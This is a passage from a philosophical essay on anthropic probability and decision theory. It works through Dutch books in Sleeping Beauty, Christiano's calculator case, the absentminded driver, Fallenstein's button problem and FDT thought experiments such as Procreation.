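This is positive, so she accepts, and she loses 5 − 3ε dollars whichever way the coin landed.

If she keeps SIA but follows CDT, she counts only the current bet, which is worth 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (5 + ε) = −10/3 + ε, so she refuses it. If she keeps EDT but uses bare exclusion, tails has a probability of 1/2 and the bet is worth 1/2 × (−20 + ε) + 1/2 × 2 × (5 + ε) = −5 + 3ε/2, so she again refuses it. She loses only when she combines SIA with EDT, because SIA doubles the weight of tails to account for the two wakings and EDT doubles the winnings for the same reason.

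A Beauty who counts the wakings neither in her probabilities nor in valuing her bets can also be made to lose money. Christopher Hitchcock published a Dutch book in 2004 against halfers, who give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking. As *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) explains, Briggs pointed out that it works only against halfers who also follow CDT. Such a book might combine a Sunday bet that pays −$15 + ε on heads and $15 + ε on tails with a waking bet that pays $10 + ε on heads and −$10 + ε on tails. A halfer who counts only the present waking values each bet at ε and accepts both. She then loses about $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, because on tails she loses the waking bet twice.

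| Beauty's combination | Briggs's waking bet | Waking bet against halfers |
|---|---|---|
| SIA with CDT | −$3.33 | −$3.33 |
| SIA with EDT | just above 0 | −$10 |
| Bare exclusion with CDT | −$7.50 | just above 0 |
| Bare exclusion with EDT | −$5 | −$5 |

The figures leave out ε except where it determines whether a bet is worth taking. Ex ante, the policy of accepting is worth about −$5 in both columns. EDT with bare exclusion gives exactly this value. CDT with SIA gives two-thirds of it, because there are one and a half wakings on average. Its value therefore always has the same sign as the ex ante value, so both give the same answer about whether a bet is worth taking.

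A Dutch book against a combination of a probability and a decision theory doesn't show which of the two to give up. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* keeps the halfer's probability and rejects CDT as unsuitable for the problem. Someone who is confident of CDT could use the same bets to argue for SIA. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* notes that there are Dutch books against both halfers and thirders, and argues that being open to one doesn't make Beauty irrational, at least if she is a halfer. Milano defends 1/3 in *Bayesian Beauty*, but also thinks that the Dutch books against halfers don't undermine the standard arguments for conditioning.

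Kai Draper and Joel Pust described a simpler Dutch book against David Lewis's version of the halfer view. On Lewis's view, Beauty raises her probability for heads to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday. On Sunday she will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and on Monday, after learning the day, she will pay 66 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. She spends $1.16 and receives $1 however the coin lands. Each sale happens only once, so the result is the same whether she follows CDT or EDT. The book fails against a double halfer, whose probability for heads stays at 1/2 on Monday.

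A bookmaker could try something similar on a Beauty who uses SIA, since her probability for heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking. He would have to offer the later bet on Monday only, without telling her the day. Hitchcock considers this unfair, because the bookmaker would be using information that Beauty lacks. If she knew his plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday, and her probability would go back to 1/2.

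All these arguments assume that Beauty wants to maximise her expected winnings. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, calls this assumption a mistake and has her use a strategy that does best in the long run. The usual strategy of this kind is the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of your wealth. Suppose that at each waking she can stake a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds. By the prior, she should maximise

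1/2 × log(1 − f) + 1/2 × 2 × log(1 + f)

which is highest at f = 1/3. That is also what the Kelly rule recommends for a single bet on an event with a probability of 2/3. Abramowitz concludes that the best strategy is the same on Sunday as on waking, and that thirders, who give heads 1/3, are safe from diachronic Dutch books while halfers are not. But the match with 2/3 depends on her treating each stake as a separate decision. If she gave tails 2/3 and also counted both stakes, as EDT would have her do, she would stake 3/5 of her wealth, which is too much.

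### The calculator

The same mistake can occur when every possible world contains the same number of people. DiGiovanni discusses an example by Paul Christiano, in which you bet on a mathematical statement X. You think X is 50% likely to be true. You check it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it shows "true". Somebody then offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. On an ordinary calculation, your probability for X is now 99% and the bet is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, so you should refuse.

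Now suppose the universe is large enough to contain N people just like you, each with their own calculator and the same offer. You care about everybody's winnings equally, and everyone who sees "true" will decide as you do. If X is true, 0.99N people see "true". If it is false, only 0.01N do. Suppose you update to 99% and then add up the winnings of everyone who decides with you. Accepting is worth

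0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ $0.88N

so you accept. If you keep X at its prior probability and add up the winnings in the same way, accepting is worth

0.5 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.5 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ −$4.5N

so you refuse.

Christiano argues that the first calculation counts the calculator's answer twice. The answer favours X by 99 to 1, and you apply that ratio once when you update and again when you count how many people saw "true" in each world. You end up betting as if the odds on X were 9,801 to 1, a probability of 99.99%. He thinks you should drop the update, because EDT requires you to count everyone if you care about them all and their decisions are correlated with yours. On his view, updating describes something that happens inside the expected utility calculation. If a belief is just the odds at which you would bet, your 99% belief is a result of that calculation, and you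 shouldn't also use it as an input.

This fixes the bet, but it has an awkward consequence for anyone who thinks beliefs are opinions about what is true. Both SIA and SSA (with everyone in the reference class) give X a probability of 99%. Christiano's calculation uses a probability of 50%, and bare exclusion wouldn't change it, because somebody sees "true" whether or not X is true. If there were no bet and you only wanted to know whether X is true, it would be strange to say you have no idea after seeing "true" on your calculator.

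The diagnosis also depends on your caring about the other people. If you want money only for yourself, you don't add up everyone's payoffs, so you need the update. Suppose the bet loses $50 instead of $1,000. With a 99% probability of winning, it is worth 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $50, or 49 cents, and you should take it. If you stayed at 50%, you would value it at −$24.50 and turn it down.

### When SIA leads to the best plan

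The table of Beauty's bets suggests that CDT goes with SIA. Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015) proves this for what he calls additive games. Beauty's total payoff in such a game is the sum of separate amounts, one from each waking, and nothing she does at one waking affects how often she wakes or what she knows at another.

Take all the wakings that she can't tell apart, and suppose she does the same act a at each. Their contribution to her ex ante expected payoff is

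Σ P(world containing v) × (payoff of a at waking v)

where the sum runs over those wakings. If she uses SIA, her probability of being at waking v is P(world containing v) divided by a constant. Her expected payoff from doing a now, if she counts only this waking, is therefore the same sum divided by that constant. The act that looks best to her on waking is the one that is best ex ante.

A halfer who follows CDT can make the wrong choice in such a game. Suppose pressing Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads, and pressing Right pays $2 at each waking if it landed tails. The halfer values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left. Before the experiment, however, the expected value of always pressing Left is $1.50, while that of always pressing Right is 1/2 × 2 × $2 = $2. A thirder who follows CDT values Left at $1 and Right at $1.33, so she correctly presses Right.

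The question is harder when the value of one choice depends on the others. Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes an absentminded driver planning her trip home from a bar. The first exit off the highway leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. The second takes her home, worth 4. If she passes both, she has to stay at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and she won't remember whether she has already passed one.

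Suppose she plans to drive on with probability p at each exit. She gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan's expected value is 4p(1 − p) + p², or 4p − 3p². The maximum is 4/3, at p = 2/3.

When she reaches an exit, she has no reason to abandon this plan if she uses thirding (SIA's rule, applied to positions in time), follows CDT, and assumes that she will keep to the plan at any other exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so thirding gives her a probability of 3/5 of being at the first and 2/5 of being at the second. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Driving on is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5.

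If she keeps the same beliefs but assumes that she will make the same decision at the other exit, she will no longer want to follow the plan. The only plan she could stick to is driving on with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19. She has combined SIA with EDT's way of counting, as in Briggs's example. A driver who follows EDT can avoid the problem by using bare exclusion. She was certain to reach an exit, so reaching one rules nothing out, and she still values each plan at 4p − 3p². According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), CDT with thirding and EDT with a generalised form of double halving agree exactly in any game where the agent never passes through the same situation twice.

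Philosophers call a plan ratifiable if, when you expect to follow it, CDT gives you no reason to do anything else. The driver's plan passed this test, and Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best ex ante plan always does. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer later showed that, with thirding, the ratifiable plans are exactly those you couldn't improve ex ante by shifting a tiny amount of probability towards any act. A bad plan can therefore be ratifiable too, if no small change would improve it.

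Conitzer describes a game in which this happens. Beauty wakes three times, and there is no coin toss. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it all three times. If her choices on the other two days match, pressing Right today earns her an extra $100, whether those choices were Left or Right. So if she follows CDT and thinks that the other two choices match, she presses Right every time and gets $100, whereas pressing Left every time would have earned her $200. If she can randomise, the best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 15% each day, which earns about $221 on average. That plan is ratifiable, but so is always pressing Right.

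Conitzer's target here is an argument for halving. James Shaw had designed a game in which a thirder earns $200 and a halfer expects $250. The game with three wakings shows that Beauty can earn too little even when nobody disputes her beliefs, since she should obviously think each day equally likely. To make the point sharper, Conitzer adds a biased coin. On heads, which has a 99% chance, Beauty plays the game just described. On tails, she receives $100 each time she presses Left. If she correctly thinks heads is 99% likely, she presses Right and expects $99. If she has somehow swapped the two probabilities, she presses Left and expects $201. She earns more because of her mistake, but it is still a mistake. This seems to me—

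as it does to Conitzer—a good reason not to judge a belief by the money it earns.

### Believing that you might be the prediction

The results so far cover agents whose choices are linked only because they are exact copies or the same person at different times. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether a suitable belief about where you are could also lead CDT to the best policy in Newcomb's problem, where the link is a prediction.

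Suppose the predictor works by running a simulation of you, and you can't tell whether you are the simulation or the real person. You give each possibility a probability of 1/2. If you are the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If you are the real person, it costs you $1,000. Taking one box is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so a causal decision theorist takes one box.

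If the predictor is right only 75% of the time, you can imagine that it tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates you on tails. You then face the choice once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. As a thirder, you assign a 1/3 chance to being the simulation, so taking one box is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Before the toss, the expected payoff is $750,000 for taking one box and $251,000 for taking both. The difference of $499,000 is one and a half times the thirder's figure because you face the choice one and a half times on average.

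Cooper and colleagues' most general method, generalised generalised thirding, doesn't need a simulation. Suppose you choose an act with probability p, and a predictor or a twin then chooses it with probability F(p). The method assigns a weight to being the predictor or twin, relative to being yourself, and specifies how much your act would change theirs if you were them. The weight times the size of that change must equal the slope of F at p. With the 75% predictor, F(p) is 0.25 + 0.5p, so the slope is 1/2. You could weight being the predictor and being yourself equally, and suppose that if you were the predictor, taking one box would raise the chance of a full box by 1/2. Taking one box is then better by 1/2 × 1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $249,500.

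They prove that the best ex ante policy is ratifiable under this method if F is differentiable (has a definite slope everywhere) and the linked agents randomise independently each time they act. An exact model with a fixed number of simulations is possible only for certain polynomials. If F is merely continuous, they can still approach the best policy through a series of simulation models that fit better and better.

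As before, bad policies can also be ratifiable. In one of their examples, the police question twins called Dorothea and Theodora about a robbery. Theodora has to decide twice whether to stay silent, without remembering the first time, and she counts as silent only if she stays silent both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both are silent, 5 if only Theodora is, 2 if neither is and 0 if only Dorothea is. If Dorothea stays silent with probability p, Theodora does so each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea's best policy is to stay silent about 88% of the time, which has an expected value of about 2.19. Never staying silent is also ratifiable, with an expected value of about 2.08. Staying silent about 36% of the time is ratifiable too, although it is her worst possible policy, with an expected value of about 1.68.

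If F can jump from one value to another, no theory of this kind always works. Cooper and colleagues describe a problem whose best policy isn't ratifiable under any theory that assigns some probability to being an exact copy who might exist and zero probability to being in a position that has no chance of arising.

A causal decision theorist might also reject the goal, because Cooper and colleagues judge policies ex ante by what you should expect given that you follow them, which is EDT's standard. If the predictor had used your genes, a follower of CDT who planned at any time after birth would still plan to take both boxes. If the predictor only made a note of your likely choice, it is hard to see why you should think you might be the note. Cooper and colleagues suggest that anything certain to act as you do may count as a copy of you, but if you have experiences, you can apparently rule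 out being something that has none.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

DiGiovanni accepts that a Beauty who combines SIA with EDT would take both of Briggs's bets, but denies that this is a mistake. If Beauty can commit on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, sees that taking every bet is a sure loss, and commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't commit, she wakes up believing that tails is twice as likely as heads and that her choice determines what happens at both wakings. Given those beliefs, the bet she is offered on waking is a good one, and the fact that she would have chosen differently on Sunday isn't a reason to refuse it.

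The payoffs give his view some support. Suppose Beauty can't commit and knows on Sunday that she will accept the waking bets. She then expects to lose 20 − ε on heads and win 10 + 2ε on tails, an average loss of 5 − 3ε/2. Taking the Sunday bet improves her average by 3ε/2, so she should take it. It only turns an average loss of about $5 into a certain one. The Dutch book therefore shows only that the waking bet is bad by Sunday's standard, and the dispute is about whether Beauty should use that standard on Tuesday.

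Still, Beauty did exist on Sunday. She would have paid almost $5 then to stop herself from betting later, and she can remember that on waking. The people in the incubator have no such past, so none of them can have bought the earlier bet, and a bookmaker can't exploit any one of them over time. The argument must then rest on the claim that they should choose as somebody would have chosen for them beforehand. DiGiovanni doesn't claim to refute people who accept this as a basic principle, but points out that they don't need the Dutch book.

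A critic might ask what it means to accept SIA if you would commit yourself to ignoring it. DiGiovanni answers that EDT tells you to choose the best available act, and that a commitment makes some acts unavailable. On his view, you still use your updated beliefs whenever you have a decision to make. One reader found it odd that this view implies most agents would stop updating. They would expect their future selves to act against their present wishes, so they would alter themselves to follow a fixed prior, and so would most of their successors. DiGiovanni replied that those successors would be following commitments made for them, and that he is under no such commitment. He also thinks an agent who makes this change should fix the prior it has at that time, which already includes what it has learned from its own existence.

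DiGiovanni's other main argument is that your beliefs shouldn't depend on your values or your decision theory. In Briggs's example, someone who uses SIA loses money if they follow EDT but not if they follow CDT. If that were a reason to reject SIA, someone who was 60% confident in EDT would have to adjust how far they updated to match that confidence. They would have to adjust again if they became more selfish, because double counting in the calculator case requires caring about other people.

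### Bets against bare exclusion

If losing bets did count against a way of updating, they would also count against bare exclusion. Conitzer gives an example with a three-sided coin that lands on heads, tails or its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in a red room on heads, once in a blue room on tails, and once in each room on edge. Each time she wakes, she presses Left or Right. Each press of Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and each press of Right pays $2 if it landed on its edge. Before the toss, always pressing Left has an expected value of 2/3 × $3 = $2, and always pressing Right has an expected value of 1/3 × 2 × $2, or about $1.33.

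Suppose she wakes in the red room and uses bare exclusion. She rules out tails and assigns 1/2 each to heads and edge. The two rooms differ only in colour, so under EDT her choice is strong evidence of what she does in the blue room. She values Left at 1/2 × $3 = $1.50 and Right at 1/2 × 2 × $2 = $2, so she presses Right. SIA gives her the same probabilities, so it doesn't help. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) uses a similar case to construct a set of bets that works against both halfers and thirders.

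She goes wrong because she has discarded the tails world, where she would also have pressed Left in the blue room and won $3. This is one of the exceptions to the proof that bare exclusion never changes your choice, because her policy affects the outcome in a world she has ruled out. An updateless agent keeps that world and presses Left.

DiGiovanni adds a case in which people have the same evidence but their choices aren't perfectly linked. You are one of ten people. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one of you, chosen at random, if it lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays them $(1 + C) on heads and costs them $1 on tails. Before the toss, your own expected gain from planning to accept is

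1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × 1

which is negative if C is less than 9.

You find that you have a red jacket. Under bare exclusion, heads still has a probability of 1/2, because somebody has a red jacket either way. If you care only about your own money, the deal then looks worth C/2, so you accept it for any positive C. Under SIA, heads has a probability of 1/11 and you accept only if C is more than 9, which agrees with the plan you would have made. Bare exclusion has the same problem if you care about everyone but think that small unconscious differences make their choices largely independent of yours. DiGiovanni presents this only as a plausible case, and knows of no peer-reviewed version. But the selfish version needs no unusual assumption about how people's choices are linked.

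### Betting odds and belief

A betting argument can show that a way of updating and a way of choosing work badly together. If you want to follow the best ex ante policy and you accept EDT, Briggs's bets and the calculator case are good reasons not to use SIA's probabilities in your decisions. To draw a conclusion about what you should believe, you must also assume that beliefs have no purpose except to guide bets.

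Cooper and colleagues' own results make that assumption hard to accept. With the 75% predictor, you could give yourself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation or a 1/2 chance of being the predictor, and take one box either way. They also note that a model with N simulations can always be replaced by one with N + 1, in which the predictor ignores the extra simulation. This raises your chance of being simulated without changing your choices. If there is a fact about how many simulations the predictor runs, we can't tell from your bets what you should think about it.

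DiGiovanni asks you to imagine a life that consists of a single decision, with no bookmakers and no long run in which luck evens out. You would presumably still want reasonable beliefs when making it. He also thinks it is inconsistent to choose a prior for its simplicity, as Christiano allows, but refuse to consider similar virtues when choosing how to update.

Conitzer looks for a case in which Beauty's bets would have to match her beliefs. He imagines a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives chocolate as soon as she makes a correct choice. She has no reason to think about her other wakings, so CDT and EDT give her the same advice, and she will bet on tails at odds that reflect how likely she thinks it is. But her bets no longer help us decide between 1/2 and 1/3, because she doesn't care about her total over the whole experiment, and so a low total wouldn't show that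 she had bet badly.

Some recent arguments about Sleeping Beauty don't involve bets. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Beauty dreams while asleep and that in her dreams she gives heads a probability of 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she learns that today is a day on which they wake her. There are more such days if the coin landed tails, so her probability for heads should fall below 1/2, and with two further assumptions about her dreaming beliefs it falls to 1/3. Pust had objected to Horgan that a sleeping Beauty could never believe that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed heads, but a dreaming Beauty could.

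## What goes wrong if you update when your choice affects whether you exist?

In the bets discussed so far, everyone who faced a choice would have existed whatever they chose. The proof that bare exclusion leaves your choices unchanged also fails when your policy helps determine whether you exist, or whether the version of you who makes the choice exists. In 2014, Benja Fallenstein devised such a case, in which a natural way of updating gives an answer that looks plainly wrong.

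### The button

Omega, the predictor from the counterfactual mugging, kidnaps you and some friends in 2014 and puts you into suspended animation. It wakes you in 2100 and hands you a box with a red button. Pressing the button costs you a small fine. (Fallenstein's original penalty was torture, but after a reader objected, Fallenstein agreed that a dollar would have made the point.) Omega explains that either humanity has survived and is flourishing, and Omega predicted that you would press, or humanity has wiped itself out, and Omega predicted that you would refuse. In any other situation, Omega would have woken you at the same time but wouldn't have given you the button.

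Humanity's fate doesn't depend on what you do now or on what Omega predicted. The prediction only affected whether you got the button. Pressing it would cost you the fine and save nobody, so you shouldn't press it.

To compare different rules, suppose humanity was as likely to survive as to die out, and Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time. Survival is worth 1,000 to you, extinction is worth 0, and the fine costs you 1. There are four possible worlds.

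| World | Prior | If your policy is to press | If your policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived, prediction right | 0.495 | button, 999 | no button, 1,000 |
| Humanity survived, prediction wrong | 0.005 | no button, 1,000 | button, 1,000 |
| Humanity died out, prediction right | 0.495 | no button, 0 | button, 0 |
| Humanity died out, prediction wrong | 0.005 | button, −1 | no button, 0 |

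An updateless agent counts every row. Fallenstein uses a stripped-down version of UDT for this, introduced in the post *SUDT*. Pressing is worth

0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × 1,000 + 0.495 × 0 + 0.005 × (−1) = 499.5

and refusing is worth 0.495 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 500. The agent refuses. The difference of 0.5 is the fine multiplied by the 1/2 chance of getting the button.

### Two ways to update

Fallenstein calls the most straightforward way of updating naive Bayesian decision theory. For each policy, you discard the worlds in which you wouldn't have the button if you followed it, rescale the rest, and work out the expected utility. If you press, the first and last rows remain, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so pressing is worth

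0.99 × 999 + 0.01 × (−1) = 989

If you refuse, the two middle rows remain, and humanity survived in only one of them. Refusing is worth

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

You therefore press, as if the button could save the world.

The probabilities in this calculation are correct. If you have the button and you are someone who presses it, humanity has almost certainly survived. But someone who refuses was just as likely to wake up in a world where humanity survived, although Omega usually wouldn't have given them the button there.

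The second rule, pseudo-Bayesian decision theory, keeps every world at its prior probability but gives a utility of zero to any world where the version of you making the decision doesn't exist. Pressing is worth 0.495 × 999 + 0.005 × (−1) = 494.5, and refusing is worth 0.005 × 1,000 = 5, so you press under this rule too.

You can see what both rules leave out by dividing each policy's value between the worlds where you have the button and the worlds where you don't.

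| Policy | Worlds where you have the button | Worlds where you don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 494.5 | 5 | 499.5 |
| Refuse | 5 | 495 | 500 |

The pseudo-Bayesian rule uses only the first column, and the naive rule divides that column by 1/2. Ignoring the second column would be harmless if it were the same for both policies, as the equivalence proof requires. Here a policy of pressing moves most of the value of humanity's survival from the second column to the first, and both rules wrongly count this as a gain.

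You can update and still refuse if you follow CDT. Whatever probability you give to humanity's survival, pressing doesn't change it and leaves you worse off by 1. You go wrong only if you update on having the button and also treat your choice as evidence about which world you are in, as an updating follower of EDT does. DiGiovanni defends that combination against Briggs's bets by denying that Beauty must judge a bet by the standard she held on Sunday. A similar defence is harder to accept here, because pressing is worse than refusing in two of the four worlds and better in none.

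### The zero of utility

Fallenstein considers repairing the naive rule by discarding a world only if you would lack the button there under every policy. You would have the button in each of the four worlds under one policy or the other, so you would keep them all and refuse. Fallenstein finds this repair ad hoc because the result depends on which acts you compare. Considering another act, even one you would never choose, could restore a world you had discarded.

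The pseudo-Bayesian rule has a different problem. The zero of a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, so adding the same number to the utility of every outcome shouldn't change which policy you prefer. In the button case it doesn't. You have a 1/2 chance of getting the button under either policy, so adding 100 to every outcome adds 50 to both totals. But if your policy changes your chance of existing, the totals rise by different amounts, which can change which policy the rule favors.

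Suppose Omega creates you only if it predicts that you will press a button, and its predictions are right 99% of the time. The world is worth 10 to you whether or not you are in it, and pressing the button lowers your utility by 1. Subtracting 20 from every utility makes the world worth −10.

| Rule | World worth 10: press | World worth 10: refuse | World worth −10: press | World worth −10: refuse |
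|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Bayesian | 8.91 | 0.1 | −10.89 | −0.1 |
| Naive | 9 | 10 | −11 | −10 |
| UDT | 9.01 | 10 | −10.99 | −10 |

Under the pseudo-Bayesian rule, you switch from pressing to refusing even though your preferences haven't changed. The rule assigns a value of zero to a world without you, which is worse than 9 and better than −11. Under the other two rules, you refuse both times, because their probabilities always add up to one.

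Fallenstein argues that the rule therefore can't be another way of writing ordinary updating, which doesn't depend on how good a world is if you aren't in it. The rule could still describe somebody's actual preferences. If you don't care at all what happens in worlds where you aren't making this decision, you should press according to UDT, and Fallenstein accepts that. But you would have to be indifferent even to a person who was exactly like you until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't hand them a button, and Fallenstein doubts that anybody is.

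A commenter under *SUDT* had proposed preferences of this sort for the counterfactual mugging. They would rank good futures above bad ones if you exist in them, but treat good and bad futures without you as equally good. In reply, Fallenstein imagined being an l-zombie, a possible mind that is never conscious but might still influence the real world, and concluded that it would be natural to still care what happened there.

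Another reader asked about an intermediate position, where you care somewhat less about worlds without you. In a counterfactual mugging that costs $100 on tails and pays $101 on heads, you would pay if fully updateless but refuse if you gave the heads world slightly less weight. In the button case, almost any discount leads you back to the mistake of pressing, even though the compromise seems reasonable in the mugging. If worlds where you don't have the button count at a fraction k of their normal weight, pressing is worth 494.5 + 5k and refusing is worth 5 + 495k, so you refuse only if k is above about 99.9%.

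The same reader also suggested splitting your utility function in two, so that your concern for others stays updateless and only your concern for yourself changes with what you observe. This works better here because humanity's survival counts in every world. Both policies then have the same value except for the fine, so you refuse.

### Is pressing the button like taking one box?

One commenter thought pressing was the right choice, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In both cases, your choice is strong evidence of something good that it doesn't cause.

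Another commenter replied that you should ask which policy you would commit to before the story began. If you commit to taking one box, the predictor puts a million dollars in it. If you commit to pressing the button, humanity's chance of survival stays at 1/2, and all you change is when Omega gives you the button and whether you pay the fine. This answers the charge of inconsistency if you take one box because it is the best policy, but not if you take it only because doing so is good news, since pressing the button is good news too.

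Someone else asked whether the case was different from the smoking lesion, a standard objection to EDT. In that problem, smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking is evidence that you have the lesion, so EDT seems to advise against it even though giving up wouldn't protect you.

In both cases your choice is a sign of something it can't affect, but the connection arises differently. In the smoking lesion, smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers across the whole population, because more of them have the lesion. In the button case, people who would press and people who would refuse are equally likely to wake in a world where humanity survived. They differ only once you leave out everyone who didn't get a button, so the pattern comes from Omega's rule for handing out buttons, much as Eddington's net ensured that all the fish in it were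 long. If you don't update on having the button, the connection between pressing and survival disappears, so being updateless is enough to solve the button case. The connection between smoking and cancer is already in the prior, so to solve the smoking lesion you also need some way to tell that your choice doesn't influence the lesion.

### A creator who predicted your choice

In other cases, ignoring your existence seems foolish. In *You're in Newcomb's Box*, the LessWrong user HonoreDB describes a game with two boxes that each contain $100. You can take both boxes or only Box B, and you keep whatever is in the boxes you take. Omega assures you that your choice will have no other consequences, but it also tells you how you came to exist. A god called Prometheus had many blueprints for human embryos, and he created only the ones he predicted would grow into people who would take only Box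 B in this situation. His predictions were very good but not perfect.

If you update on your existence, you take both boxes, because you exist, both boxes are full, and taking both gets you $200 instead of $100.

If you choose by policy, you have to include the worlds in which Prometheus leaves your blueprint in the file. Suppose his predictions are 99% accurate, and let v be the dollar value you place on your life without the prize, compared with never existing. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × (v + $100), and taking both is worth 0.01 × (v + $200). One box is better unless v is below about −$99. HonoreDB mentions people who would hate to stop existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. If that means v is zero, they should still take one box by this standard, because taking one earns $99 on average and taking both earns $2.

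ArisKatsaris, a commenter, objects that this gives the wrong picture of who wins. In Newcomb's problem, people who take both boxes usually end up poorer than those who take one. In Prometheus's game, the people who exist and take both boxes have $100 more than those who take one, though there are fewer of them. That is true if you count only the people Prometheus created, but someone defending the policy would count all the blueprints.

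To make the policy look worse, ArisKatsaris changes the choice to a million dollars or horrible self-mutilation, and has Prometheus create only people he expects to choose the mutilation. If Prometheus is 99.99% accurate, about 10,000 people would mutilate themselves for every one who took the money. ArisKatsaris would take the money, since he already knows which kind of person he is. But if you valued existing enough, the best policy, judged by the prior, would be to mutilate yourself.

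Defenders of taking one box reply that the argument "I already exist" would also make you take both boxes in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where you can see whether the million dollars is there. The predictor puts it there only if she expects you to leave the other box behind, so people who would take both rarely see the million. ArisKatsaris is willing to take both in that case too. He thinks a commitment to taking one box would have to include taking it when it was visibly empty, to make sure it never was, and he regards this as doublethink. But another commenter points out that the Prometheus problem never requires this, because you can't see your own non-existence.

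Another argument for taking one box is that Prometheus might predict your choice by running a conscious simulation of you. You might then be the simulation, and taking one box could cause him to create the real you. Cooper and colleagues show how a follower of CDT can take one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason. But this argument doesn't apply to HonoreDB's Prometheus, who only inspects blueprints, which aren't conscious.

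### Do you owe your existence to evolution?

HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with natural selection. You exist because your ancestors had traits that led them to reproduce, and you have probably inherited many of those traits. If your choice can determine what a predictor put in a box, perhaps your decision about having children can determine, in the same sense, whether evolution produced you. Anyone who takes one box would then have a reason to have as many descendants as possible, even by immoral means. HonoreDB asks readers to refute this argument.

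Several commenters answered that evolution doesn't predict anything. It works on people who already exist, and many people who leave no descendants have lived well. The argument also requires some link between your choice and your ancestors' choices, but your ancestors had never heard the argument, so it wasn't why they had children. One commenter allowed for a 95% chance that you will choose as your parents did and still saw nothing to gain by doing so, since you already know that they had you. HonoreDB replied that the same logic would lead you to take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

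Another reader compared this case, too, with the smoking lesion. Your genes may give you an urge to have children, but once you have noticed the urge, whether you follow it may tell you nothing more about your genes. But in Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to your final decision. On this view, the argument from evolution works only if your ancestors made their choices through the same process of deliberation as you, which seems very unlikely for most people.

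### Procreation

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz provides the missing connection with a case about functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) describes an agent that asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, rather than which of its physical actions would. The outcome can include effects on anyone else who uses the same procedure.

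*On Functional Decision Theory*, by Schwarz, describes a case called Procreation. You are deciding whether to have children, and you are certain that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that you wouldn't exist. You place a high value on existing, even miserably, so it would be better if FDT recommended having children, and therefore it does. A follower of CDT takes it as settled that his father had a child, so he has no children himself and is much happier.

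*Defending Functional Decision Theory*, by the LessWrong user Heighn, values a life without children at $1,000,000 and a life with them at $100,000. It assumes that if you follow FDT, having children gives you a 0.99 chance of existing and not having them gives you a 0.01 chance.

| Agent | Value of having children | Value of not having them |
|---|---|---|
| Follows FDT | 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 | 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 |
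| Follows CDT | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |

These figures put the value of never existing at $0. If you valued it at more than about $91,000, FDT would recommend not having children. The $0 reflects a real preference between a miserable life and none, and adding the same amount to all three outcomes wouldn't change the result, so it doesn't have the same problem as the pseudo-Bayesian rule's zero. Schwarz also rules out a high value for never existing when he says that you value even a miserable existence highly.

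Heighn accepts that followers of FDT have worse lives here, but says that followers of FDT and CDT face different problems. The father follows FDT, so only a child who follows FDT has to reason as though its own existence were at stake. Heighn suggests reversing the comparison by making the father follow CDT, so that followers of FDT would live happily without children and followers of CDT would almost certainly not exist. That doesn't seem right, because a father who followed CDT and faced this choice would probably have had no children, whatever theory they might have followed.

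Heighn's other version, Procreation*, is fairer because your father used the same decision procedure as you, whichever one that is. Followers of FDT then exist but are miserable, while followers of CDT almost certainly never exist. Heighn counts this as a win for FDT.

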